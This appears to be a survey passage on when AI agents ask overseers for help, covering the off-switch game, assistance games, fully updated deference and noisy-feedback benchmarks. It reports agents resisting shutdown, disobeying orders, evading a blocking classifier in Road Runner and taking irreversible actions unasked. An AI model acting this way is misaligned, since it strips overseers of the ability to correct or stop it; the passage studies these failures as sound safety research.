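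The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer about one section. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the chance of survival to roughly 32%. With a billion steps, a million queries and ten million sections, each wrong guess is 100 times safer, but there are 1,000 times as many, so the chance of survival falls to about 0.001%.

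An agent can avoid this result if the overseer follows a rule from a known class that isn't too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule matching every possible pattern of answers. In the proof, the right answer can change arbitrarily from section to section, so there is no limit to this number. By contrast, suppose a doctor operates on every tumour above a certain size, and the agent doesn't know the cutoff. Under any such rule, a doctor who operates on the smaller of two tumours also operates on the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. If the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be spread out enough that they don't keep falling close to the borderline. This second condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

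Under these conditions, the agent of Plaut and colleagues gives each candidate rule a weight and adjusts the weights using queries at random times. At each step it picks a rule by weight and looks at the action the rule recommends. It then compares the current situation with the most similar one in which it asked for help and the overseer chose that action. If the two differ too much, the agent asks for help. The weights limit how many mistakes it makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks fall towards zero.

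An agent could achieve this safety and still accomplish little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to MDPs in which some actions have permanent effects and the agent must also earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the overseer would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap early is charged for every later step. In the worst case, regret is therefore up to about T times the limit on regret in the catastrophe problem. That limit now falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Multiplying by T gives

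T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of queries grows at the same rate. The next table shows this as the share of steps on which the agent asks, leaving out constant factors.

| Quantities describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a query, 1 million steps | Share of steps with a query, 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

The agent needs a nearby answer in every region it might visit, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Realistic situations often take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that recorded demonstrations could replace many of the queries. Unlike Kosoy's result, theirs covers an infinite number of states, but it guarantees only that the agent's performance will approach the overseer's, which may not be the best possible.

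### Choosing which side effects to ask about

Sometimes the agent knows exactly what its actions will do but not which changes its user would mind. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch quickly. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving a box, which might hold something fragile, or opening a door. The robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

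The robot first works out which questions could matter. It plans as if the user allowed every uncertain change and notes which features the plan would alter. It then keeps replanning with various combinations of those features off limits until no new features appear. In the example, it never needs to ask about one of the boxes and one of the doors, because no best plan would alter them.

If the robot can ask about only k features, it chooses the question q with the smallest maximum regret. This is

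MR(q) = max [ u(q′, C) − u(q, C) ],

where the maximum is over every alternative question q′ and every set C of changes that the user might really allow. The term u(q, C) is the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow after asking q.

Suppose the robot has a safe route and can ask the user one question. Crossing a rug would save six minutes, and moving a box would save three. The robot estimates that the user is unlikely to let it cross the rug but likely to let it move the box.

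| Question | Time saved if allowed | Maximum regret | Probability of permission | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.1 | 0.6 minutes |
| Box | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.9 | 2.7 minutes |

Under minimax regret the robot should ask about the rug, while under VOI it should ask about the box. If the probabilities come from long experience with similar users, the robot should use the average. The worst-case rule is better with a new user, when the probabilities would be little more than guesses, or when one large shortfall matters more than several small gains.

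The robot never makes a change without permission, so the most it can lose here by asking a poor question is time. Requiring permission is also a worst-case rule, and the case for it is stronger than the case for choosing questions that way. If the robot instead decided whether to break a vase by the average consequences, it would need to estimate both the vase's value and the chance that the user minds. An error in either estimate could make permanent damage look worthwhile.

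In 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found the best question by the minimax standard. Its advantage over a faster heuristic was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without a known safe plan. The robot asks until it finds one or proves that none exists, and aims to minimise the average number of questions. Both methods depend on a complete list of features, since the robot can't ask about a side effect that its model leaves out.

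### From human blocking to recent tests

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment, used constant human supervision instead of queries. A person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe the researchers had defined. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

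In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, the agent learned to play well without causing any. Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, which counted as a catastrophe. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier failed to recognise the danger. Correcting mistakes in the training labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent.

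In Pong, an agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was not blocked from causing one never stopped causing them, apparently because it kept forgetting how bad they were.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was low because the agent attempted catastrophes often. An agent that already mostly avoided them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same training set would take 110 days of continuous watching. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated at least a year. They suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, and cited the original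 work on ARL as a source of techniques.

Later experiments suggest that selective help can replace much of the monitoring. In a simulated lunar landing task, *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024) reports an average of about 18 queries instead of 200, with a very similar failure rate. For robots that learn in the real world, *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

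*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conditions closer to those they would face after release. The agent has no contact with the expert during training, and must then decide when to hand over control in environments that have changed since training.

Language-model agents don't reliably check before they act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that the new seat is available before it cancels. In some of the benchmark's tests, agents took an irreversible action and only then refused the task. Training may help, since *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that a model trained to ask for help on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. None of these experiments tests whether the assumptions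 behind the formal guarantees hold in practice.

### Competence, novelty and delay

The guarantees depend on the overseer's competence and on the kind of help the overseer gives. An agent that matches an unsafe overseer is also unsafe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a task with almost no risk, it may be better not to give it to an AI. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never wander into a complicated disaster may still fail to recognise one developing from the agent's actions. It is therefore better for the agent to copy such a person's actions than to rely on that person to decide which actions to block.

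The agent must also recognise when a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which no existing method can do. In their example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that simply compares sizes would wrongly treat the spots as alike and have no reason to ask. The classifier in Road Runner failed in much the same way when the agent moved to an unusual part of the screen.

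Delay is a problem when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down for the overseer, but traffic on a busy road can't be slowed this way. In some tasks the agent can hold back an unfamiliar action until someone has reviewed it, but it needs something safe to do while it waits, and a car can't always stop where it is.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no overseer but can always abstain safely, for a reward of zero. Otherwise it follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations but could be arbitrarily harmful elsewhere. An agent that tries the policy in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tries the policy only within a limited distance of familiar situations, and its average regret per round falls towards zero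 if the situations come from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this. The agent's best option is then to abstain every time, which teaches it nothing.

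## Why an uncertain agent prefers to keep asking, and when that preference ends

The agents in the previous section ask for help because their designers gave them a rule for when to do so. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued that uncertainty alone could give an agent a reason to stay in contact with its overseer. Suppose an agent's only goal is to bring about what its overseer wants, but it is unsure what that is. It expects to do better with the overseer's answers than without them, so it has a reason to ask and to leave alone anything the overseer uses to answer, including an off switch. That reason is only as strong as the value of information (VOI) of the overseer's next answer.

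### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the argument to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three choices:

- Act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
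- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more. Waiting is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, or max(U, 0) for short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

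The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the better of acting at once and switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. If Rob were more confident and put the value between −10 and 90, booking at once would be worth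 40 and waiting 40.5, so Rob would still prefer to wait, but only slightly.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human's decision depends on U. If something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, decided whether the robot was switched off, waiting would teach the robot nothing and could never beat the better of its other two choices. If the robot is certain of U, waiting gains it nothing, and any chance that the human makes the wrong choice is a reason not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes, for several models of human error, that a robot without uncertainty disables its switch when the human is not fully rational.

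Asking the human also has no query cost in this game. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this. With a query cost of 2, Rob would still propose the hotel in the first case, where waiting gains 8, but not in the second, where it gains 0.5.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one where an assistant and a user act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant does not know at the start. In ARL, the overseer only answers questions, whereas the assistant in an assistance game can learn from anything the user does.

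Garber and colleagues cite an argument by Shah and colleagues (2020) that using a single policy for both learning and acting is better than first learning a reward function and then acting on it. With a single policy, behaviour such as asking questions can emerge from the assistant's own planning. For example, an assistant arranging a trip could renew the user's passport first, since every destination requires it, and ask about the destination only when it has to book something. If the user mentions a city in the meantime, the assistant never needs to ask. An agent that had to finish learning before it acted would have to guess in advance which questions would matter.

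An agent may still have a reason to ask about the user's goals after watching the user for a long time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an agent can learn from a person who acts as if alone. Suppose the agent considers two goals equally likely. Under the first goal the user has one best action, and under the second that action is one of two equally good ones. When the user takes it, the agent's belief in the first goal rises only to two thirds, even if the user never makes mistakes. If the two goals have exactly the same best actions, the agent learns nothing from watching. In either case, asking about the goals themselves could reveal which one the user has.

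Theory for longer interactions is recent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the assistant sees the human's actions but not the information behind them. They measure performance by the gap between the total reward the human and assistant get and what the best pair of policies would have gotten.

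### Asking and being bound by the answer

Rob can't book the hotel once Alice rejects it. The off-switch game therefore combines hearing the human's answer with being bound by it, and one can be worth more than the other.

In the example of the stack of old papers, the agent was 95% sure that the papers should go, and the owner's answer was wrong 20% of the time. The answer was worth nothing because the agent would clear the papers either way. If the agent has to obey the answer, its expected value falls from 8.5 to 7.4, so it would prefer not to be bound by the answer, although it has no reason to avoid asking.

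Neth finds the same problem in the hotel example. With values between −10 and 90, Rob does better to book without asking if the chance that Alice's answer doesn't match her real preference is more than about 1.2%. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent keeps all its options after learning something, and deferring removes one of them.

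A general threshold follows from the same arithmetic. Let G be what the action is expected to gain in the cases where it is good, and L what it is expected to lose in the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Acting at once is worth G − L. If the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a binding answer is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. When acting is better than doing nothing, the agent prefers to be bound only if

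ε < L / (G + L).

| Decision | G | L | Highest error rate the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 70% sure | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Papers, 95% sure | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

L is also the value of perfect information, so an agent with little to learn from its overseer will tolerate few mistakes.

This threshold assumes that the overseer is equally likely to err whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a human who errs mostly when U is close to zero, which makes deferring more attractive. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

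Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is the rate at which π(U) rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from a human whose decisions track the value of the action, and the second is what the robot would lose if those decisions were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

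Neth also argues that some agents would not value the answer because they don't meet the other conditions of Good's theorem. An agent designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating takes so much computation that real agents can only approximate it. An agent that assigns any probability to updating wrongly can sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information.

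The objection about mistaken answers is the most serious, because it applies even to an ideal reasoner. Designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down the right reward function. If the overseer can err, the agent's deference depends on its prior over the overseer's preferences, and Neth points out that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

### Fully updated deference

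Even a perfect overseer's answers lose value as the agent learns. Suppose the agent's belief about an action's value is a normal distribution with mean 1. The next table shows how much a perfect answer is worth as that distribution narrows.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 |

If each query reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, the agent asks when the standard deviation is 1 but not when it is 0.5. The value of asking falls faster and faster as the standard deviation shrinks, because the agent's estimate must be increasingly far from the truth for the answer to change its decision.

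*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into an argument against relying on uncertainty to keep an agent under control. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the argument with an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The agent concludes that blue paperclips are wrong and considers the other two possibilities equally likely. If each product is worthless to someone who wants the other, and the humans would achieve, say, 60% of the best possible result without the agent, its options are these:

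| Option | Expected share of the best possible result |
|---|---|
| Make red paperclips or yellow staples | 50% |
| Make half of each | 50% |
| Accept being switched off | 60% |
| Stay on, find out what people want, then make it | Up to 100% |

The last option makes the agent resist when it would otherwise let the programmer press the switch. The programmer's reaction is very useful as evidence, but the agent gains nothing from being off. An agent that foresees how much it will learn also has a reason to resist from the beginning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. The human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game, but a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

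Designers can't easily remove the last option. If they made the agent believe that human behaviour is no evidence about its goal, it would lose its only reason to accept being switched off, which was that it expected people to pursue something close to that goal. If some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, the agent will eventually average over the goals that remain possible and act as if the average were a fixed goal.

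When an agent stops asking, the danger is that it may be wrong about what its overseer wants, and the overseer can then no longer correct it. If the agent has correctly learned what its overseer wants, it has good reason to stop asking, and trying to switch it off would probably be a mistake.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in comments printed in the essay. Russell replied that the agent starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, and that it would let itself be switched off for the reasons in the original paper. He also defended giving an agent a method for learning human values instead of a list of them, arguing that someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write an algorithm that does and prove it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a method for learning all human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences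 themselves. But he answered that nobody has such a method, and that a flawed one gives the agent no reason to accept being switched off.

The essay adds that the same reasoning applies if the learned goal differs from the real one by only 0.1%. That is right about the agent's incentive, but the harm depends on what the agent gets wrong. Slightly misjudging its owner's taste in hotels would do little damage, but leaving out something the owner cares about could do a great deal.

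### When the agent's model is wrong

Deference can also end early if the agent starts with a mistaken model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. In the example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely types of preferences the human has. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the agent calculates the risky action to be worth 2 or 54.

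The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the human has the second type of preferences, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected value by 2.5. The most the human can gain in any other case is 2, so the agent does more harm than good on average. An off switch doesn't prevent this if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent understands the order and may know the human's preferences exactly, but it calculates that continuing is better.

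The result improves if the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and switch the agent off if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But this fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even an agent without any error shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward only matches what the agent would have earned by continuing, its behaviour depends on trivial details. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids the switch if doing so would bring a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

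In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a human's preferences from a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. They prove that if the human is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model achieves a better outcome than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

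In simulations, the robot had either too many or too few features to describe what the human cares about. With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than the robot that always obeyed. For example, a cleaning robot that has no concept of noise might treat an order to stop vacuuming near a sleeping baby as a mistake.

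Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it also infers the human's preferences from that order alone, choosing those that make the order most probable. It then works out what it would have done based on those preferences. If its model is complete, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

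Carey describes an error that this test would miss, because a test based on the agent's own predictions can detect only mistakes that the agent is able to represent. Suppose the agent represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. It then appears to predict the human's choices perfectly and passes the test, but whenever it carries out the action itself, it does the worse version. If the better version is shutting down, the agent will ignore every order to do so.

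### When the agent and the overseer know different things

Garber and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational human and an agent with the correct model may do better if the agent sometimes acts without asking. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files on a computer running version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent has code that works on only one version. The user knows which version the computer runs, the agent knows which version its code works on, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

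| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. The user refuses on version 1.0, where the average result is negative, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is positive. The expected value of always asking is 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value is 1.75. The agent knows what the user wants in every case, but it runs legacy code without asking because the user would refuse that code on version 1.0, where it works.

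If the agent could tell the user which code it had, it could ask every time, and the expected value would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an agent loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. Conversely, an agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent asks about both types of code when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type without asking and ask only about the other. This plan works because the user can infer from a request which type of code the agent has. In another example, an agent that always asks will almost never ask if it is allowed to send one extra message.

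In all these examples, the agent acts alone because this raises the reward it shares with the human. Garber and colleagues say this can still be a problem, because a reward function may leave out some of what the human cares about. They assume a single round, a rational human and that asking doesn't lower the reward, and they don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

### What keeps an answer worth its cost

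An agent might remain uncertain because it has a broad prior, because people's preferences change, because it meets new situations, or because its overseer knows things it doesn't. These reasons affect the value of information (VOI) very differently. In the papers example, with a query cost of 2 and a perfectly reliable answer, asking is worthwhile if the agent is between 20% and 90% sure that the papers should be discarded.

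A broad prior, which is part of Russell's reply, delays when the agent stops asking, but not by much. If each yes-or-no answer rules out half the remaining reward functions, an agent that starts with a million equally likely candidates needs about 20 answers to find the right one. With a trillion candidates, it needs about 40. A broad prior helps mainly because it is more likely to include the true reward function, so the agent is more likely to be right when it stops.

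Changing preferences can restore the value of an answer after it has fallen to zero. Suppose the owner says to clear the papers, but each month there is a 2% chance that the owner will come to need them. A new answer is worth 1.9 after five months and 2.3 after six, so the agent should ask again at six months. If the monthly chance is 0.1%, the agent should wait nearly nine years. The result that an agent should ask first and then stop for good doesn't apply here, because it assumes that rewards never change. The agent will ask again only if its model allows the owner's preferences to change.

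New situations have a similar effect. An agent that has learned what to do with old papers may be only 70% sure about a box of photographs, and a perfect answer would again be worth 6. This depends on the agent recognising that photographs are different, which the plant-watering agent failed to do with cacti.

An agent with nothing left to learn about preferences can still benefit from asking an overseer who knows facts it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences could still choose disastrously if it lacked a fact that the person knew. In the File Deletion Game, the agent knows every payoff, yet asking about modern code is worth 2.5 more than running it or giving up. Asking keeps this value as long as the agent can't find out the version for itself. Garber and colleagues point out that a powerful AI may observe more than people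 do. This reason to ask is therefore least dependable for the systems that cause the most concern.

Even when one of these reasons keeps VOI above the query cost, the agent may not accept a binding answer. When it is 90% sure, it will give up at most 2 for a perfect answer about the papers. But if answers were free and binding, it would accept them only from an owner who was wrong less than 18% of the time.

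### Asking too much

An agent can also ask far more than its overseer would like. When one answer applies to many later decisions, even a slight doubt is worth resolving. An agent that is 99.9% sure about the papers gains 0.02 from a perfect answer about one stack, but 20 if the answer settles what to do with 1,000 similar stacks. With a million stacks, asking at a query cost of 2 is worthwhile unless the agent's doubt is below one in ten million. If queries are free and delay does no harm, an agent whose overseer sometimes errs never has to stop asking, because enough further answers could always change its mind.

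Continuing to ask is reasonable if the decisions recur and the query cost reflects the overseer's time. The agent will ask too often if the query cost is too low or doesn't account for earlier questions. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 small decisions a day and each question takes its user five seconds. Each answer might be worth slightly more than five seconds of the user's time, but asking about every decision would take nearly seven hours. A fixed query cost is the same for the last question as for the first, even though the last is more tiresome. A cost that rises with each question, or a daily limit, would make the agent choose which questions to ask.

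Designers might accept some excess questions to keep an agent open to correction, and might even make it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that received noisy information about what a customer wanted. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that knows nothing about its user's preferences can't tell which action to propose. Milli and colleagues made robots more obedient by adding features to the robots' models. This avoids some of the problem because the agent can still learn that the extra features don't matter, but its obedience declines as it learns.

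### What a designer can expect from VOI

VOI can make an agent ask useful questions, take account of the answers and protect its contact with the overseer for as long as it expects to learn enough from it, but it can't guarantee that the agent will stop when told to. Neth describes the difficulty as a dilemma. Proving that an agent always defers requires strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, which real agents may not satisfy. Weaker assumptions cover more agents, but little can be proved from them. An agent that defers almost every time may still be unsafe, because a single exception could do permanent harm. Neth borrows Russell's example of an agent whose plan to stop climate change turns the sky orange forever.

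Carey therefore proposes a separate shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify and that works even if the agent's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and should have a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not provide one, and the agents in the paper that avoid their off switches show why the incentives are hard to get right. In such a system, the agent would use VOI to decide when to ask, but its estimate of the overseer's reliability would not influence whether an order to stop worked.

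## Handling wrong answers and answers the agent can influence

To work out what an answer is worth, an agent must estimate how often its overseer is wrong. If the estimate is right and the mistakes are random, the agent can compensate by asking again. For example, if each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the agent has to make five times as many queries. In the Boltzmann model, an overseer's β falls as they tire during a long session. An agent that tracks this fall will value late answers less and can save its questions for the next day.

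Repeating a question doesn't help if the overseer always misjudges that kind of situation. An agent that assumes the errors are independent becomes more confident in the mistake with every answer.

### When the agent's model of its overseer is wrong

An agent can be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. At worst, such a mistake moves the robot's belief strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

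The agent can also be wrong about how the person decides. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares an agent that knows how a person is irrational with one that always assumes the Boltzmann model. In random MDPs and a driving simulation, using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a nearby reward because they don't see a much larger one further away. The Boltzmann agent infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

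No model of a person is exact, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this for agents that learn from demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that when actions are continuous, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but from whom the agent learns a badly wrong reward. This person differs from the model at precisely the actions in the agent's data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

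Their second result is more encouraging. If the person's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The smoothness condition roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but they also give a simple navigation task that doesn't.

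### Tests with simulated overseers

Researchers need thousands of answers to compare methods, so they usually use a program as the overseer. Early tests mostly used programs that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with more realistic programs. One followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good, and a fourth called similar clips equal. A fifth weighted the end of a clip most heavily, so a moment ten steps before the end counted about a third as much as the final one.

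Lee and colleagues tested two leading methods on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm. Both methods did fairly well when the overseer skipped pairs or called them equal. On the harder walking task, allowing these answers worked even better than forcing the overseer to choose from every pair. But both methods often did poorly when the overseer gave wrong answers, including at an error rate of 10%. A standard correction, which trains the reward model to be less certain of every answer, didn't help.

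The benchmark's error types are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for instance, adapts them to yes/no feedback. Their main weakness is that they make accidental mistakes equally likely on every pair of clips. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Kethireddy and Das simulated overseers whose mistakes depend on what they see. Some made more mistakes when the two clips looked alike, and others when one robot used much more force in its joints than the other, which can make its movement look unstable. Li and colleagues changed between 10% and 40% of the answers.

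RIME, a method that tries to detect and remove wrong answers, was designed for mistakes that occur at random. In tests, some kinds of non-random mistakes made it much less effective, and methods without such a filter did better in most settings. There were exceptions, such as one walking task where RIME coped better with mistakes related to force than with random ones.

One of the simulated overseers made its mistakes on the pairs the reward model was least certain about, which are also the pairs many selection rules choose to ask about. An agent that selects questions by uncertainty could therefore get wrong answers much more often than it would if it asked about ordinary pairs.

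Real answers can be worse than any of these simulations. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human comparisons of a robot hand handling a pen. The answers contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random guesses would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. The annotators may instead have been judging something the programmed reward leaves out, in which case it is a poor measure of what they wanted.

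### When the overseer is busy

An overseer with other work to do may miss the moments when an answer would help most. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) had a robot learn to sort coloured cups while a person nearby copied words by hand. Their method, Active AMPS, described in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, calls the person over only if no action in the current state has received more approval than disapproval and the robot has taken a minimum number of actions since its last call.

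Twelve people tried this method and two others, with 12 robot actions for each.

| Who decides when the person watches | Actions that received feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The person (AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at fixed intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, when it is unsure (Active AMPS) | 3.0 | 136 |

People completed 77.5% more work with Active AMPS than when they decided for themselves when to give feedback, and the robot received 48.5% less feedback. Nearly three quarters of the extra work came from having the robot call them. Compared with calling at fixed intervals, choosing when to call increased the work done by 13.4% and reduced feedback by a further 25%. The robot learned about equally well in all three conditions, although 12 actions are too few to reveal much of a difference. In a longer simulation with an overseer who was always right, Active AMPS asked about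 19 actions instead of 185 and still learned faster than the version with fixed intervals.

The method depends on the person coming when called and giving correct feedback. In the experiment, the robot stopped asking about a new state after a single approval, so it would not ask again if that approval was a mistake.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people could answer, the agent can calculate the value of information (VOI) of asking each one and subtract a penalty for taking that person's time. Suppose the agent with the stack of old papers is 70% sure that they should be discarded. It can ask the owner, who is always right, with a penalty of 2, or a housemate, who is right 80% of the time, with a penalty of 0.5.

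| Value of clearing the papers | Net gain from asking the owner | Net gain from asking the housemate |
|---|---|---|
| +10 if right, −20 if wrong | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9 |
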